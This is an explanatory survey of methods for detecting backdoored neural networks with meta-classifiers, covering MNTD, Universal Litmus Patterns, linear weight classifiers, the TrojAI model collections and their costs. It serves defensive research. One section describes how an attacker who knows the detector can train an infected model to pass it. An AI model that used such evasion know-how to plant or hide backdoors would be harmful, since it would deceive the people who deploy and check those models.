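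The shadow models can be much less accurate than the suspect model and still be good enough for detection, so a defender with too little data to train a usable classifier can still train them. In their main tests, Xu and colleagues gave the defender 2% of each training set and the attacker 50%. For CIFAR-10, the defender's share was 1,000 pictures. The clean shadow models trained on them classified 39.3% of test pictures correctly, compared with 61.3% for the clean models under test.

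### Sampling varied backdoors

Xu and colleagues call the random sampling in steps 1 and 2 jumbo learning. Each trigger turns an input x into

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)t + αx).

The mask m is 1 where the trigger applies and 0 elsewhere, t is the trigger's pattern, and α is its transparency. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.6 and the pattern has the value 1.0 at that point. If the mask is 0, the pixel stays at 0.6. If the mask is 1 and α is 0, the pixel takes the pattern's value, 1.0. If the mask is 1 and α is 0.9, the pixel becomes 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, a change that is hard to see.

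The formula therefore covers patch attacks, which have a small mask and no transparency, and blended attacks, which have a mask over the whole input and high transparency. For audio, the mask selects a stretch of time instead of an area.

For pictures, a fifth of the infected shadow models had a trigger that covered the whole picture and had a transparency between 0.8 and 0.95. The others had a square trigger, from 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels, in a random place. A quarter of these squares were opaque, and the rest had a transparency between 0.5 and 0.8. The researchers chose each pixel of the pattern at random and poisoned between 5% and 50% of the data. For film reviews, the trigger was a random phrase of one or two words.

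This variety is meant to stop the meta-classifier from learning to recognise only one trigger. But the formula calculates each new pixel from the old pixel in the same place, so it cannot produce backdoors that bend the picture, as WaNet does. The infected shadow models also had only one target class each. Xu and colleagues suggest adding new kinds of backdoor to the shadow models as attackers invent them, although MNTD detected several kinds that its shadow models did not contain.

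### From outputs to features

For a query x_j, a model f produces a list of scores f(x_j), one for each class. With k queries, the features that represent the model are

R = [f(x₁) ‖ f(x₂) ‖ … ‖ f(x_k)],

where ‖ means joining one list to the next. If the model has c classes, R has c × k numbers.

Xu and colleagues gave each model ten queries and listed its class scores in query order. A model with ten classes therefore gives 100 features, and a classifier for the 43 German traffic signs would give 430. The two-layer network takes this list and produces one number, which is higher for models that look infected.

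The features contain only outputs, so models with different designs can produce lists of the same length. But the models must have the same classes in the same order, so a meta-classifier trained on digit models does not work on a traffic-sign model. In the main tests, the shadow models also had the same design as the models being tested.

### Why both labels are needed

Two clean networks trained on the same data still give different outputs if they start from different random weights. The meta-classifier has to distinguish these harmless differences from the ones a backdoor causes.

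Suppose the score for "airplane" on one query ranges from 0.05 to 0.60 among both clean and infected models. On a second query, it ranges from 0.08 to 0.12 among clean models and from 0.15 to 0.25 among infected ones. A meta-classifier trained on labelled clean and infected models can learn to ignore the large differences on the first query and use the small ones on the second.

The meta-classifier needs clean examples to learn the normal range of each feature, and so to learn that 0.15 is unusual. It needs infected examples to learn which departures from that range suggest a backdoor. If each of 100 features independently fell outside its normal range in 1% of clean models, 63% of clean models would have at least one unusual feature. A defender who refused every model with an unusual feature would then refuse most of the clean ones. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a version of MNTD trained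 only on clean models did no better than chance on some tasks.

### Tuning the queries

Random queries tell the defender little, because infected and clean models behave alike on most inputs. MNTD therefore searches for useful queries while it trains the classifier. It chooses the query set X and the classifier's weights θ to minimise

Σ L(META(R_i(X); θ), b_i)

over all the shadow models. Here R_i(X) holds the features of shadow model i, META is the two-layer network, and b_i is 1 if the model is infected and 0 if it is clean. The loss L is small when the network's score matches the label.

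The queries start as random noise. At each step, the defender calculates how the loss would change with each pixel of each query, working backwards through the meta-classifier and then the shadow models. They then adjust the pixels and the meta-classifier's weights to reduce the loss, without changing the shadow models. The calculation requires access to the shadow models' internals, which the defender has. For the suspect model, the defender needs only its outputs on the finished queries.

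A colour picture from CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so ten queries add 30,720 numbers that the defender can adjust. With so many adjustable numbers, the method can easily overfit to the shadow models it trains on. Xu and colleagues kept a separate group of shadow models for validation, which can reveal overfitting.

Without query tuning, AUC fell by up to 30%. The tuned queries for digits concentrated on small local patterns, probably because most of the infected shadow models had small local triggers.

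For film reviews, MNTD tunes embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language network, because words cannot change gradually as pixels can. The defender must then feed these embeddings directly into the suspect model, so black-box access is no longer enough.

### The original MNTD results

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on models trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, spoken commands, electricity records and film reviews. The electricity models classified customers as households or businesses, and the film models classified reviews as positive or negative.

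For each attack, the researchers trained 256 infected models with varied triggers. One attack used an opaque trigger on a small part of the input, and the other blended a faint trigger into all of it. They also trained 256 clean models for each task. No shadow model had exactly the same backdoor settings as a model under test. The AUC scores were:

| Task and trigger | MNTD | Neural Cleanse | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | STRIP |
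|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, local | 99.8% | 92.4% | 73.3% | 56.1% | 85.1% |
| Digits, blended | >99.9% | 89.9% | 78.6% | ≤50% | 66.1% |
| CIFAR-10, local | 92.0% | 53.7% | 86.0% | 88.4% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 95.5% | 57.2% | 74.6% | 58.6% | 81.5% |
| Speech, local | 99.9% | 91.2% | 79.7% | ≤50% | 89.8% |
| Speech, blended | 99.8% | 96.7% | 82.9% | ≤50% | 85.9% |
| Electricity, local | 98.1% | – | 56.1% | 56.5% | ≤50% |
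| Electricity, blended | >99.9% | – | 93.5% | ≤50% | ≤50% |
| Film reviews, local | 89.2% | – | 88.3% | 95.7% | – |

MNTD had the highest score in eight of the nine tests and averaged 97%.

Neural Cleanse is the only baseline in the table designed to judge whole models. It could not handle electricity records or film reviews, because its outlier test needs at least three classes. It did well on digits and speech but was close to chance on CIFAR-10, even for triggers of at most 25 pixels. Liu, Lee and colleagues had also found it unreliable on CIFAR-10.

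The other baselines were designed for different tasks. Activation clustering looks for two groups among the activations of a model's training examples. Spectral signatures give each training example a suspicion score. STRIP mixes an input with clean ones and treats the model's continued confidence as a sign that the input contains a trigger. To compare spectral signatures and STRIP with MNTD, Xu and colleagues averaged each method's scores over the training set. They say it would be unfair to conclude from this that either method works badly at its own task. Spectral signatures beat MNTD on film reviews, but they need the attacker's training data.

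The results also favour MNTD because its meta-classifier was trained on similar triggers, though not the exact ones. Both the models under test and many of the shadow models used small square patches or faint blends made of random pixels as triggers.

### Universal Litmus Patterns

Kolouri and colleagues also feed tuned inputs to labelled models and train a classifier on the outputs. They call the inputs universal litmus patterns, after the paper strips that test for acid. With M patterns z₁ to z_M and a classifier h, the defender minimises

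Σ_n L(h(g(f_n(z₁), …, f_n(z_M))), c_n) + λ Σ_m R(z_m).

Here f_n(z_m) holds the outputs of model n for pattern m, before the network converts them into probabilities, and c_n is the model's label. The function g joins the outputs into one list, as in MNTD. The last term, R, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth patterns. λ sets the weight of this term.

The classifier h is simpler than MNTD's because it has no hidden layer. The researchers tried taking the average or the maximum of the outputs over all the patterns, which leaves one feature per class, but this worked no better than joining the outputs. During training they switched off random parts of the labelled models so that the patterns would depend less on the details of one network design.

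The backdoors also differ from MNTD's in that each one sends a single source class to a single target class. For example, a trigger might make the model classify stop signs as speed limit signs but have no effect on other signs. For digits, Kolouri and colleagues trained ten infected models for each of the 90 pairs of source and target.

They made 20 triggers for each dataset, measuring 7 × 7 pixels for Tiny-ImageNet and 5 × 5 for the others. Ten triggers went into the models used for training and the other ten into the models used for testing, so the detector never saw a test trigger beforehand. For traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, the pairs of source and target classes in the test were also new. The AUC scores were:

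| Dataset and network | Random noise (best result) | Modified Neural Cleanse | 1 pattern | 5 patterns | 10 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, VGG-like | 94% | 94% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-like | 68% | 59% | 68% | 99% | 100% |
| Traffic signs, VGG-like | 61% | 74% | 75% | 88% | 90% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-like | 58% | – | 55% | 96% | 96% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-like | 61% | – | 86% | 94% | 92% |

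With one pattern, the meta-classifier sometimes did little better than guessing, but five patterns were nearly always enough. Using ten instead of five improved the score only slightly at most, and slightly lowered it on Tiny-ImageNet, where ten patterns give 2,000 features.

The noise column supports the case for tuning. In that baseline, the researchers fed random pictures to the same labelled models and trained only the classifier. It did poorly on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet. On digits, one noise picture was enough to reach 94%, so a high score on digits is weak evidence that any detector works, including MNTD.

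The comparison with Neural Cleanse is less informative because Kolouri and colleagues tested a modified version rather than the published one. They searched every pair of source and target classes for a trigger that worked, and scored the model by the most successful pair. They also assumed that the defender knew the trigger's size, and left out the part of the original search that shrinks the mask.

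Poisoning fewer pictures can make a backdoor harder to detect. In the digit experiments, the infected models were trained on one triggered picture for every two clean ones. When the researchers reduced the ratio to 1 in 100, five tuned patterns still scored above 95%, but random noise fell to nearly 60%. Using different trigger sizes in training and testing also made detection harder, with an AUC of only 80% to 83% on traffic signs.

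Kolouri and colleagues suggest why the patterns work without containing the attacker's trigger. An infected network has learned to treat its trigger as an important feature of the target class, and it recognises features wherever they appear in a picture. Tuning fills each pattern with many trigger-like shapes, so there is a good chance that the network reacts to one of them. The researchers present this as an intuition and did not test it separately.

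*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* lists ULP among the detectors that need no data. That is true for someone who already has the patterns and classifier, because testing a model takes only a few queries. But producing them requires training labelled models, which takes data for the task.

### An attacker who knows the detector

An attacker who knows MNTD's queries and classifier can include the classifier's score in the training loss and produce an infected model that passes, with almost no drop in accuracy or attack success. The same approach defeats ULP, but Kolouri and colleagues found that the outputs of these evasive models still clustered separately from those of clean models and ordinary infected ones. A defender who expected such an attack might therefore be able to train a more complex classifier to catch it.

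Xu and colleagues responded by making part of the detector random. In MNTD-robust, the defender fills the two-layer network with random weights, never trains them, and tunes only the queries until the network gives clean models low scores and infected models high ones. This is possible because the queries contain so many adjustable values.

The attacker may know the whole procedure, but not the random weights or the queries that depend on them. The defender can draw new weights for each model or batch of models and tune new queries without retraining the shadow models.

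To test this, the researchers had the attacker draw a different set of random weights, tune queries for it, and train infected models to evade that copy of the detector. They then judged the models with the defender's version. These are the AUC scores for MNTD-robust:

| Task and trigger | Ordinary infected models | Models trained to evade |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, local | 99.4% | 88.5% |
| Digits, blended | 99.5% | 81.9% |
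| CIFAR-10, local | 97.0% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 84.4% | 75.6% |
| Speech, local | 96.6% | 88.9% |
| Speech, blended | 91.9% | 90.5% |
| Electricity, local | 99.9% | 97.3% |
| Electricity, blended | >99.9% | 88.8% |
| Film reviews, local | 96.8% | 94.8% |

Evasion lowered the average score from 96% to 89%. Every score in the right-hand column is lower than the one beside it, although Xu and colleagues write that detection sometimes improved under attack. They may have been referring to two scores in that column, for local triggers on CIFAR-10 and in film reviews, which are higher than plain MNTD's scores against ordinary infected models.

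When attackers did not try to evade detection, adding randomness had mixed results. MNTD-robust did better than plain MNTD on film reviews (96.8% against 89.2%) but much worse on blended triggers in CIFAR-10 (84.4% against 95.5%).

The attacker in this test prepared for only one random detector. A more determined attacker could draw many sets of random weights and train a model to evade all the corresponding detectors at once. That model might also evade the defender's detector. The figures under attack therefore cover only one strategy.

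### Newer tests

The largest newer comparison, in *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025), uses 2,000 models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The models include convolutional networks for digits and CIFAR pictures, and vision transformers, a more recent design, for traffic signs. Some are clean, and the others have patch or blended triggers. The paper's own detector, which searches for a working trigger and needs no labelled models, beat MNTD, Neural Cleanse, ABS and all 39 competition entries.

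According to Popovic and colleagues, MNTD failed to detect all the infected models because it relies on the defender's shadow models resembling the models an attacker actually produces, and in this competition they did not. One possible difference is trigger size, as the competition's patches were as large as 10 × 10 pixels, while those in Xu and colleagues' shadow models were at most 5 × 5. But size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because MNTD had detected larger triggers in the original tests.

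The best of the 39 entries was itself a meta-classifier, trained on the weights of 1,000 labelled models that the competition supplied. These models came from the same source as the test models, so the entrants did not have to guess what the attacker would do. Unlike MNTD, the entry needed white-box access. The result fits Popovic and colleagues' explanation, since learning from labelled models worked comparatively well when those models were realistic. A recipient outside a competition has no such supply of labelled models.

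*BadBone* (2026) also reports results that vary with the kind of model. It studies backdoors in networks that users adapt to a new task by adding a learned pattern to the input, without changing the weights. The researchers trained 400 shadow models on CIFAR-10, half of them infected, and 50 meta-classifiers. MNTD was likely to flag infected BiT-M-RN50 models, but less likely to flag infected models based on ResNet18 and ResNet50. ABS classified all six infected models as clean. The test was small and was meant to show that a new attack is hard to detect.

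*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) reports that MNTD detected few of the backdoors introduced when someone compresses a model by rounding its weights, although Neural Cleanse easily detected most of them.

These failures are consistent with the claim in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* that detectors trained on labelled models rely heavily on known types of attack. The paper also says that researchers have tested many detectors only on fixed combinations of dataset, network and backdoor. It proposes a rival detector, but its criticism applies fairly to the original MNTD results, where the same trigger formula produced the shadow models and most of the models under test.

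Jumbo learning can also produce varied models for testing a detector. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) uses it this way for networks that locate and name the objects in a picture. The researchers followed MNTD's approach, choosing the trigger's pattern, size and position and the poisoning rate at random for each infected model. They used three attacks, including one that makes objects invisible to the network and one that makes the network misname them. For each combination of two datasets and two network designs, they had 18 clean models and 18 infected by each attack, which gave 288 models for testing their detector.

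### Comparing a model with trusted copies

A semantic backdoor responds to a kind of natural picture that the model was never meant to handle, rather than to an added pattern. For example, an attacker might add pictures of flowers to a vehicle classifier's training set and label them all as trucks. MNTD's trigger formula cannot describe such a backdoor because there is no mask or pattern to sample.

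Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, propose a detector for this case. They imagine a consumer protection authority that pays a company to train a model and then checks the result. They note that nobody had tested ULP on semantic backdoors. Like ULP, their detector needs labelled models, but it uses them only to set a threshold.

The authority first trains 14 clean models and 14 infected ones on its own computers. The clean models use the data and training settings the company should have used. Only their random starting weights and the order of the training pictures vary, so the differences between the trained clean models show how much variation is normal.

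To compare two models, the authority runs both on the same pictures. For each picture it calculates

1 − (z₁·z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖),

where z₁ and z₂ are the two models' lists of class scores before conversion into probabilities. The result is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The distance between the models is the standard deviation of these results over all the pictures. A suspect model's score is its median distance from the clean models, and the authority refuses the model if that score is above a threshold.

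The labelled models determine the threshold. Suppose the clean models score between 0.10 and 0.18, and the infected ones between 0.22 and 0.35. Any threshold from 0.18 up to 0.22 separates them, so the authority picks the midpoint, 0.20. If the two ranges overlap, it picks the threshold that maximises

J = true positive rate + true negative rate − 1.

J is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for guessing.

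Berta and colleagues judged each of the 28 models using a threshold set from the other 27. For CIFAR-10 models with ordinary training, J was 0.86 when they used the test pictures for the comparison, so 26 of the 28 judgements were right. J rose to 1 when the authority asked for adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures altered to mislead it. K-Arm, a newer method related to Neural Cleanse, reached 0.36 at best on the same groups of models.

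The researchers chose their distance measure after comparing many alternatives on some of these models, so the results may slightly overstate how well the detector works. With the measure fixed, the detector also did well on three other network designs, with J equal to 1 for two and 0.86 for the third.

Many of the infected models tended to assign unfamiliar pictures of all kinds to the infected class, as well as the ones the attacker had chosen. If other backdoors have a similar effect, strange inputs such as MNTD's tuned queries could reveal it. This may help explain why meta-classifiers can work without the attacker's trigger.

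The authority in this scenario owns the complete training set, knows the training settings and can ask for adversarial training. Someone who downloads a finished model can use the method only if the publisher has released the data and the settings.

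## How many labelled models a meta-classifier needs, and what they cost

The consumer authority that Berta and colleagues imagine needs only 28 labelled models, because it uses them to set a single threshold. A meta-classifier has many more values to learn, and the original tests of MNTD and ULP used far larger collections:

| Method and dataset | Clean models | Infected models | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
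| MNTD, each task | 2,048 | 2,048 | All for training, with 256 more for validation |
| ULP, digits | 900 | 900 | Half for training, half for testing |
| ULP, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 500 | 800 for training, 200 for testing |
| ULP, traffic signs, each of two network designs | 1,000 | 1,000 | Half for training, half for testing |
| ULP, Tiny-ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,000 | Separate training and test sets |

A recipient would not need the test models, which only measure how well the method works. Not counting them, ULP used 800 to 1,000 models on digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, less than a quarter as many as MNTD.

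Since recipients can train these models themselves, the main costs are computing time and clean data.

### Smaller collections

Xu and colleagues varied the number of shadow models in two tests, which used local triggers in digits and CIFAR-10. They considered the result with 128 clean and 128 infected models already good, and AUC kept rising as they added more. A defender can therefore start with a sixteenth of the full collection and accept some loss of accuracy.

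A defender with white-box access may need fewer still. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, trained a meta-classifier that reads a model's weights instead of its outputs. For each weight, they measured how well its value alone separates infected models from clean ones, using

σ_k = |AUC_k − 0.5|.

A weight that is usually lower in infected models might have an AUC of 20% and be as useful as one with an AUC of 80%. They kept the 1,000 weights with the highest σ and fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each weight's value by a coefficient, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the model is infected.

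This method generally needed about 50 labelled models. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, 20 were enough for an AUC above 95% with both network designs tested.

With too few models, some weights separate clean models from infected ones by chance. If a defender has ten of each, a weight unrelated to the backdoor has about a 1 in 92,000 chance of separating them perfectly. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so around 120 would do so by chance. With 25 models of each kind, the expected number is practically zero, although many irrelevant weights would still look fairly useful for telling the two kinds apart.

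These small collections work only if the weights line up from one model to the next. The neurons in a layer have no natural order, so two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in different positions. Huster and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the weights within each block of the network from smallest to largest. The results on models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, which supplied 250 labelled models per task, show how much this matters:

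| Task and network | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, convolutional | 54% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 71% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 100% | 100% |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | 44% | 90% |

Without sorting the neurons, a meta-classifier trained on more than 200 models did no better than guessing on traffic signs. These networks all started from random weights. When models are fine-tuned copies of the same original, their neurons mostly stay in place, and sorting tends to throw away useful information. The defender can then subtract the original's weights from each copy and look only at the changes. MNTD doesn't need sorting because it uses the models' outputs, which don't depend on the order of the neurons.

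### Computing time

Each of MNTD's shadow models for digits took about 12 seconds to train on a consumer graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 2080. Training the meta-classifier and tuning the queries took another 125 seconds. The total is

4,096 × 12 + 125 = 49,277 seconds,

or about 13.7 hours, not counting the validation models. Checking a suspect model then took 2.6 milliseconds.

In the same test, Neural Cleanse took 57 seconds per suspect model and needed no shadow models. MNTD therefore saves time overall only after about 860 checks. With 256 shadow models, it would save time after about 56. Someone using MNTD to check one download would spend most of the time on preparation, but a site that hosts thousands of models for the same task can spread that time across all of them.

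Kolouri and colleagues similarly report that ULP took about 20 milliseconds to check a traffic-sign model, while their modified version of Neural Cleanse took about 30 minutes. These figures exclude the time needed to train the labelled models.

Digit classifiers are among the cheapest networks to train. The next table shows how long it would take one graphics card to train collections of different sizes, ignoring the meta-classifier:

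| Time per model | 50 models | 256 models | 4,096 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 10 minutes | 51 minutes | 13.7 hours |
| 10 minutes | 8 hours | 1.8 days | 28 days |
| 1 hour | 2.1 days | 10.7 days | 171 days |

The shadow models don't depend on one another, so a defender can train them in parallel. Sixteen cards would finish the 171-day job in under 11 days, but the defender would still pay for 4,096 hours of computing.

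A shadow model should take less time to train than the suspect model did, because it learns from less data. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, a model that takes an hour to train on 2% of the training set would take about 50 hours on all of it.

### Clean data for the shadow models

The 2% that Xu and colleagues gave the defender amounts to 1,000 pictures for CIFAR-10. For the other tasks it was roughly as follows, with the accuracy of the clean models that each side could train:

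| Task | Defender's data | Defender's models | Models under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 pictures | 95.1% | 98.5% |
| Spoken commands | 615 recordings | 66.0% | 83.4% |
| Electricity records | 75 customers | 79.7% (AUC) | 95.9% (AUC) |
| Film reviews | 190 reviews | 72.6% | 74.7% |

The amount of data doesn't grow with the number of models. The same 1,200 pictures can train all 4,096 digit classifiers.

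Xu and colleagues gave the defender more data for a classifier of dogs and cats, 10% of the training set or 2,000 pictures, because networks for this task are harder to train. A recipient who relies on refusing infected models therefore still has to collect clean data. On CIFAR-10, MNTD used 1,000 clean pictures, while adversarial neuron pruning removed most backdoors with 500.

### Why variety matters

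A larger collection of models helps little if all its backdoors are alike, so MNTD varies them. The more classes there are, the fewer examples a collection provides of each target class. With ten classes, 2,048 infected models provide about 205 examples per target, and 128 provide about 13. With 1,000 classes, 2,048 models provide only about two.

But the defender may not need an example of every possible backdoor. Each of Kolouri and colleagues' backdoors on Tiny-ImageNet makes the model mistake one class for another, which allows 200 × 199 = 39,800 ordered pairs of classes. Their 1,000 infected models could cover at most 2.5% of these pairs, and the test used only pairs absent from training. ULP still reached an AUC of 94%, so it must have learned something that many backdoors have in common.

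However, the triggers in that test were the same size as those in training. On traffic signs, ULP scored lower when the trigger size changed between 5 × 5 and 7 × 7, a difference of only two pixels in width. Good results on new triggers can therefore depend on how closely they resemble the training triggers.

### New triggers and attacks

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on several kinds of backdoor that its shadow models did not contain. For comparison, the first row of the table gives its AUC on the kind that the shadow models did contain.

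| Backdoor in the models under test | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small square, as in the shadow models | 99.8% | 92.0% |
| Five new shapes, including an apple and a heart | 96.7–99.9% | 89.4–97.6% |
| One changed pixel in each corner | 100% | 97.0% |
| All-to-all attack | >99.9% | 98.6% |
| Trojan Attack | >99.9% | 98.9% |
| Latent attack | 99.1% | 92.8% |

The all-to-all result is especially useful because Neural Cleanse, which assumes a single target, scored 51% on digits and 52% on CIFAR-10. MNTD's shadow models also had only one target each, but the meta-classifier still recognised backdoors with ten targets. It scored 100% on electricity records. Xu and colleagues left out speech and film reviews because the all-to-all attack rarely succeeded on those tasks.

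In a latent attack, the backdoor stays inactive until the user fine-tunes the model for their own task. The researchers did this fine-tuning before running the detector, so the result doesn't show whether MNTD can find the backdoor in the model as downloaded.

The Trojan Attack needs no training data, because the attacker retrains the finished model on inputs reconstructed from it. Xu and colleagues describe this as manipulating the model's parameters, but the attacker still changes them by training. The test therefore provides little evidence about the handcrafted backdoors of Hong and colleagues, who set the weights directly.

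MNTD did well on interrupted triggers in other kinds of data too. For film reviews, the trigger was a "yes" at the start and an "oh" at the end, whereas the shadow models were trained only on single-phrase triggers. The AUC was 94% for film reviews, 93% for speech and 100% for electricity records.

A new backdoor isn't necessarily harder to detect. The five new shapes change many more pixels than the squares in the shadow models, and several CIFAR-10 rows show better detection than for the familiar kind. Each row also covers only one attack, and the models for each shape all had that shape in the same place. MNTD can also miss familiar kinds of trigger, as it did with some of the patch and blend backdoors in Popovic and colleagues' test.

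### Substitute data and unfamiliar networks

A recipient may not have data from the same source as the model's training set. To test this case, Xu and colleagues trained shadow models for digits on USPS, an older set of handwritten digits with 7,291 training pictures. For CIFAR-10, they picked ten similar classes from Tiny-ImageNet. Tiny-ImageNet has no airplanes or horses, so they used rockets and camels instead.

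| Models under test | Shadow models from the same source | Shadow models from substitute data |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, local trigger | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Digits, blended trigger | >99.9% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10, local trigger | 92.0% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10, blended trigger | 95.5% | 93.8% |

The substitute sets worked almost as well, except on local triggers in CIFAR-10. But they were larger than the defender's original 2%. The ten Tiny-ImageNet classes had about 5,000 pictures, while the CIFAR-10 sample had 1,000. A defender with a small substitute set might do worse.

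The suspect model may also have a different design from the shadow models. For the dogs-and-cats task, Xu and colleagues used six common network designs. They tested each one with a meta-classifier trained only on the other five, using 32 clean and 32 infected shadow models of each design. They report 640 shadow models in total, although five times 64 is 320. The AUC ranged from 81% for ResNet-18 to 90% for DenseNet-121.

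The differences between designs mean little, because each score comes from only 16 clean and 16 infected models. At an AUC of around 85%, the standard error is about 7 points. The researchers give no result for familiar designs on this task, so it's unclear how much of the loss comes from the change of design and how much from the harder pictures or the smaller collection. They expect more shadow models to help.

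Kolouri and colleagues ran a similar test on traffic signs. They trained 600 VGG-like and 400 ResNet-18-like networks with randomly varied depth and width, and infected half of each group. Patterns tuned on one fixed design still worked on these networks. The patterns lost some sensitivity when moved from one family to the other, so the researchers recommend using labelled models from the same family as the suspect.

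### The TrojAI collections

The largest public source of labelled models is TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran as a series of competitions. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count 19,264 models totalling 3.3 terabytes, about half of them infected. The models cover image recognition, object detection, language tasks, malware detection and agents trained by trial and error in simulated environments.

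In the detection rounds, the organisers released a labelled training set and kept the test models on their own servers. An image-classification round in June 2020 came with 1,000 training models, and a language round in March 2021 with 1,656. The organisers later reduced the training sets, in some cases to one clean model and one infected one, to encourage detectors that need few examples.

The organisers trained many more models than the collection contains. They had 28,235 left over, some because they weren't accurate enough and others because they were surplus, and 15,464 of these came from one language round. They required accuracy because a badly trained network makes consistent mistakes that a detector can confuse with a backdoor. Clean and infected shadow models should likewise be about equally accurate, or the meta-classifier may learn to recognise poor accuracy instead of backdoors.

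Huster and colleagues, whose work IARPA funded, entered the same linear weight classifier in six rounds. Another TrojAI team trained classifiers on summary statistics of the weights, such as their means, norms and singular values. The table gives each method's AUC and the best score by any method other than the linear classifier.

| Round and task | Training models | Network designs | Linear classifier | Weight statistics | Best other method |
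|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 144 | 2 | 96% | – | 96% |
| 11, image recognition | 288 | 3 | 99% | – | 96% |
| 13, object detection | 121 | 3 | 52% | 75% | 93% |
| 14, simulated agents | 238 | 2 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 15, question answering | 120 | 3 | 97% | 95% | 99% |
| 16, simulated agents | 222 | 2 | 89% | 95% | 100% |

Rounds 13 and 15 had almost the same number of training models, about 40 for each network design, but the linear classifier scored 52% in Round 13 and 97% in Round 15. Huster and colleagues attribute the low score to differences in distribution and triggers between Round 13's training and test models. The only entry that scored above 80% in that round worked by reconstructing triggers.

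Changing only the trigger doesn't always make a meta-classifier fail. In an experiment on Fashion-MNIST, Huster and colleagues trained a meta-classifier on models with one trigger and tested it on models with another. The triggers were a checkerboard that changed a small part of the picture and a faint watermark. With sorted weights, the AUC was between 83% and 100%.

Round 9 shows the effect of having too few models. Its 210 training models covered three language tasks and three network designs. Huster and colleagues needed a separate classifier for each of the nine combinations, which left about 23 models per classifier, and many classifiers did poorly. They then added the round's test models to the training set, which these outnumbered by at least two to one, and tested on a third set. After that, every classifier reached at least 60%, and the average was 77%.

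Extra models helped, but the problem remained hard. For question answering, the classifier did worse on RoBERTa than on two less complex networks. Huster and colleagues suggest that backdoors are easier to hide in a network with spare capacity. Reese and colleagues report that detection by weight statistics got worse as networks grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. Larger networks also have more features, so a classifier needs more examples to avoid overfitting. A defender with a large suspect model may therefore need more labelled models, each of which also takes more compute to train.

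According to Reese and colleagues, a detection technique that works on images often fails on language, and the teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods to each new kind of data.

### Reusing models

Someone whose suspect model matches a public collection can avoid most of the computing by using its labelled models. Public collections include TrojAI's training sets, the labelled models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, and the models that Kolouri and colleagues trained for ULP. Huster and colleagues used the first two and trained only the Fashion-MNIST models themselves.

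MNTD and ULP need labelled models with the same classes as the suspect model, and the linear classifier also needs them to have the same network design.

When no collection fits and the suspect is a fine-tuned copy of a well-known public model, the defender can make shadow models by fine-tuning the same original, which is usually much faster than training from scratch. Reese and colleagues report that detection was also much easier in this situation, because a detector can compare each model with the original. They trained models from scratch where they could, partly to make the competitions harder.

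Several recipients could also share one collection of shadow models, and each could use it to tune their own MNTD-robust detector. If tuning takes as long as ordinary meta-training did for digits, it adds about two minutes.

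## Refusing a model without a labelled collection

The infected models in a labelled collection are harder to get right than the clean ones, because the defender has to guess what attackers will do. Training only clean models avoids this guess and halves the training. Other detectors use no shadow models and look for signs of a backdoor in the suspect model's weights or in its responses to artificial inputs.

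### Training on clean models only

Xu and colleagues built a version of MNTD that learns from clean shadow models alone. Its two-layer network learns to give every clean model a high score, and the defender refuses a suspect model that scores low. To train it, the defender chooses the network's weights θ, the queries X and a boundary ρ to minimise

½‖θ‖ + (1/ν)(1/m) Σ max(0, ρ − META(R_i(X); θ)) − ρ,

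where m is the number of clean models and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. The final −ρ rewards a high boundary, the sum penalises clean models that score below it, and the ‖θ‖ term stops the network from inflating every score by using large weights. The constant ν sets how many clean models the defender will tolerate below the boundary. With ν = 0.05 and 2,048 clean models, about 102 would end up there.

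The AUC scores for this version were:

| Task | Local trigger | Blended trigger | All-to-all attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 61.6% | ≤50% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.0% | 73.8% | 70.4% |
| Speech | 87.5% | 85.9% | – |
| Electricity | 94.4% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| Film reviews | ≤50% | – | – |

MNTD scored at least 89% in all of these tests when it was also trained on infected models. The version trained only on clean models did no better than chance against the Trojan Attack on either digits or CIFAR-10. Against the latent attack, it scored 98.8% on digits but no better than chance on CIFAR-10.

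Xu and colleagues note that some of these results are worse than random guessing, and leave the explanation to future work. An AUC below 50% means infected models tend to look more typical than clean ones. Suppose the "airplane" score on some query ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 among clean models, while a backdoor holds it close to 0.5. A detector trained only on clean models will rate the infected models as very typical. A classifier that was also trained on infected models can learn that a score so close to 0.5 is suspicious.

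Query tuning may add to the problem, because without infected models it can't search for inputs on which clean and infected models behave differently. It can only find inputs on which clean models behave alike, and infected models may give the same answers on those inputs.

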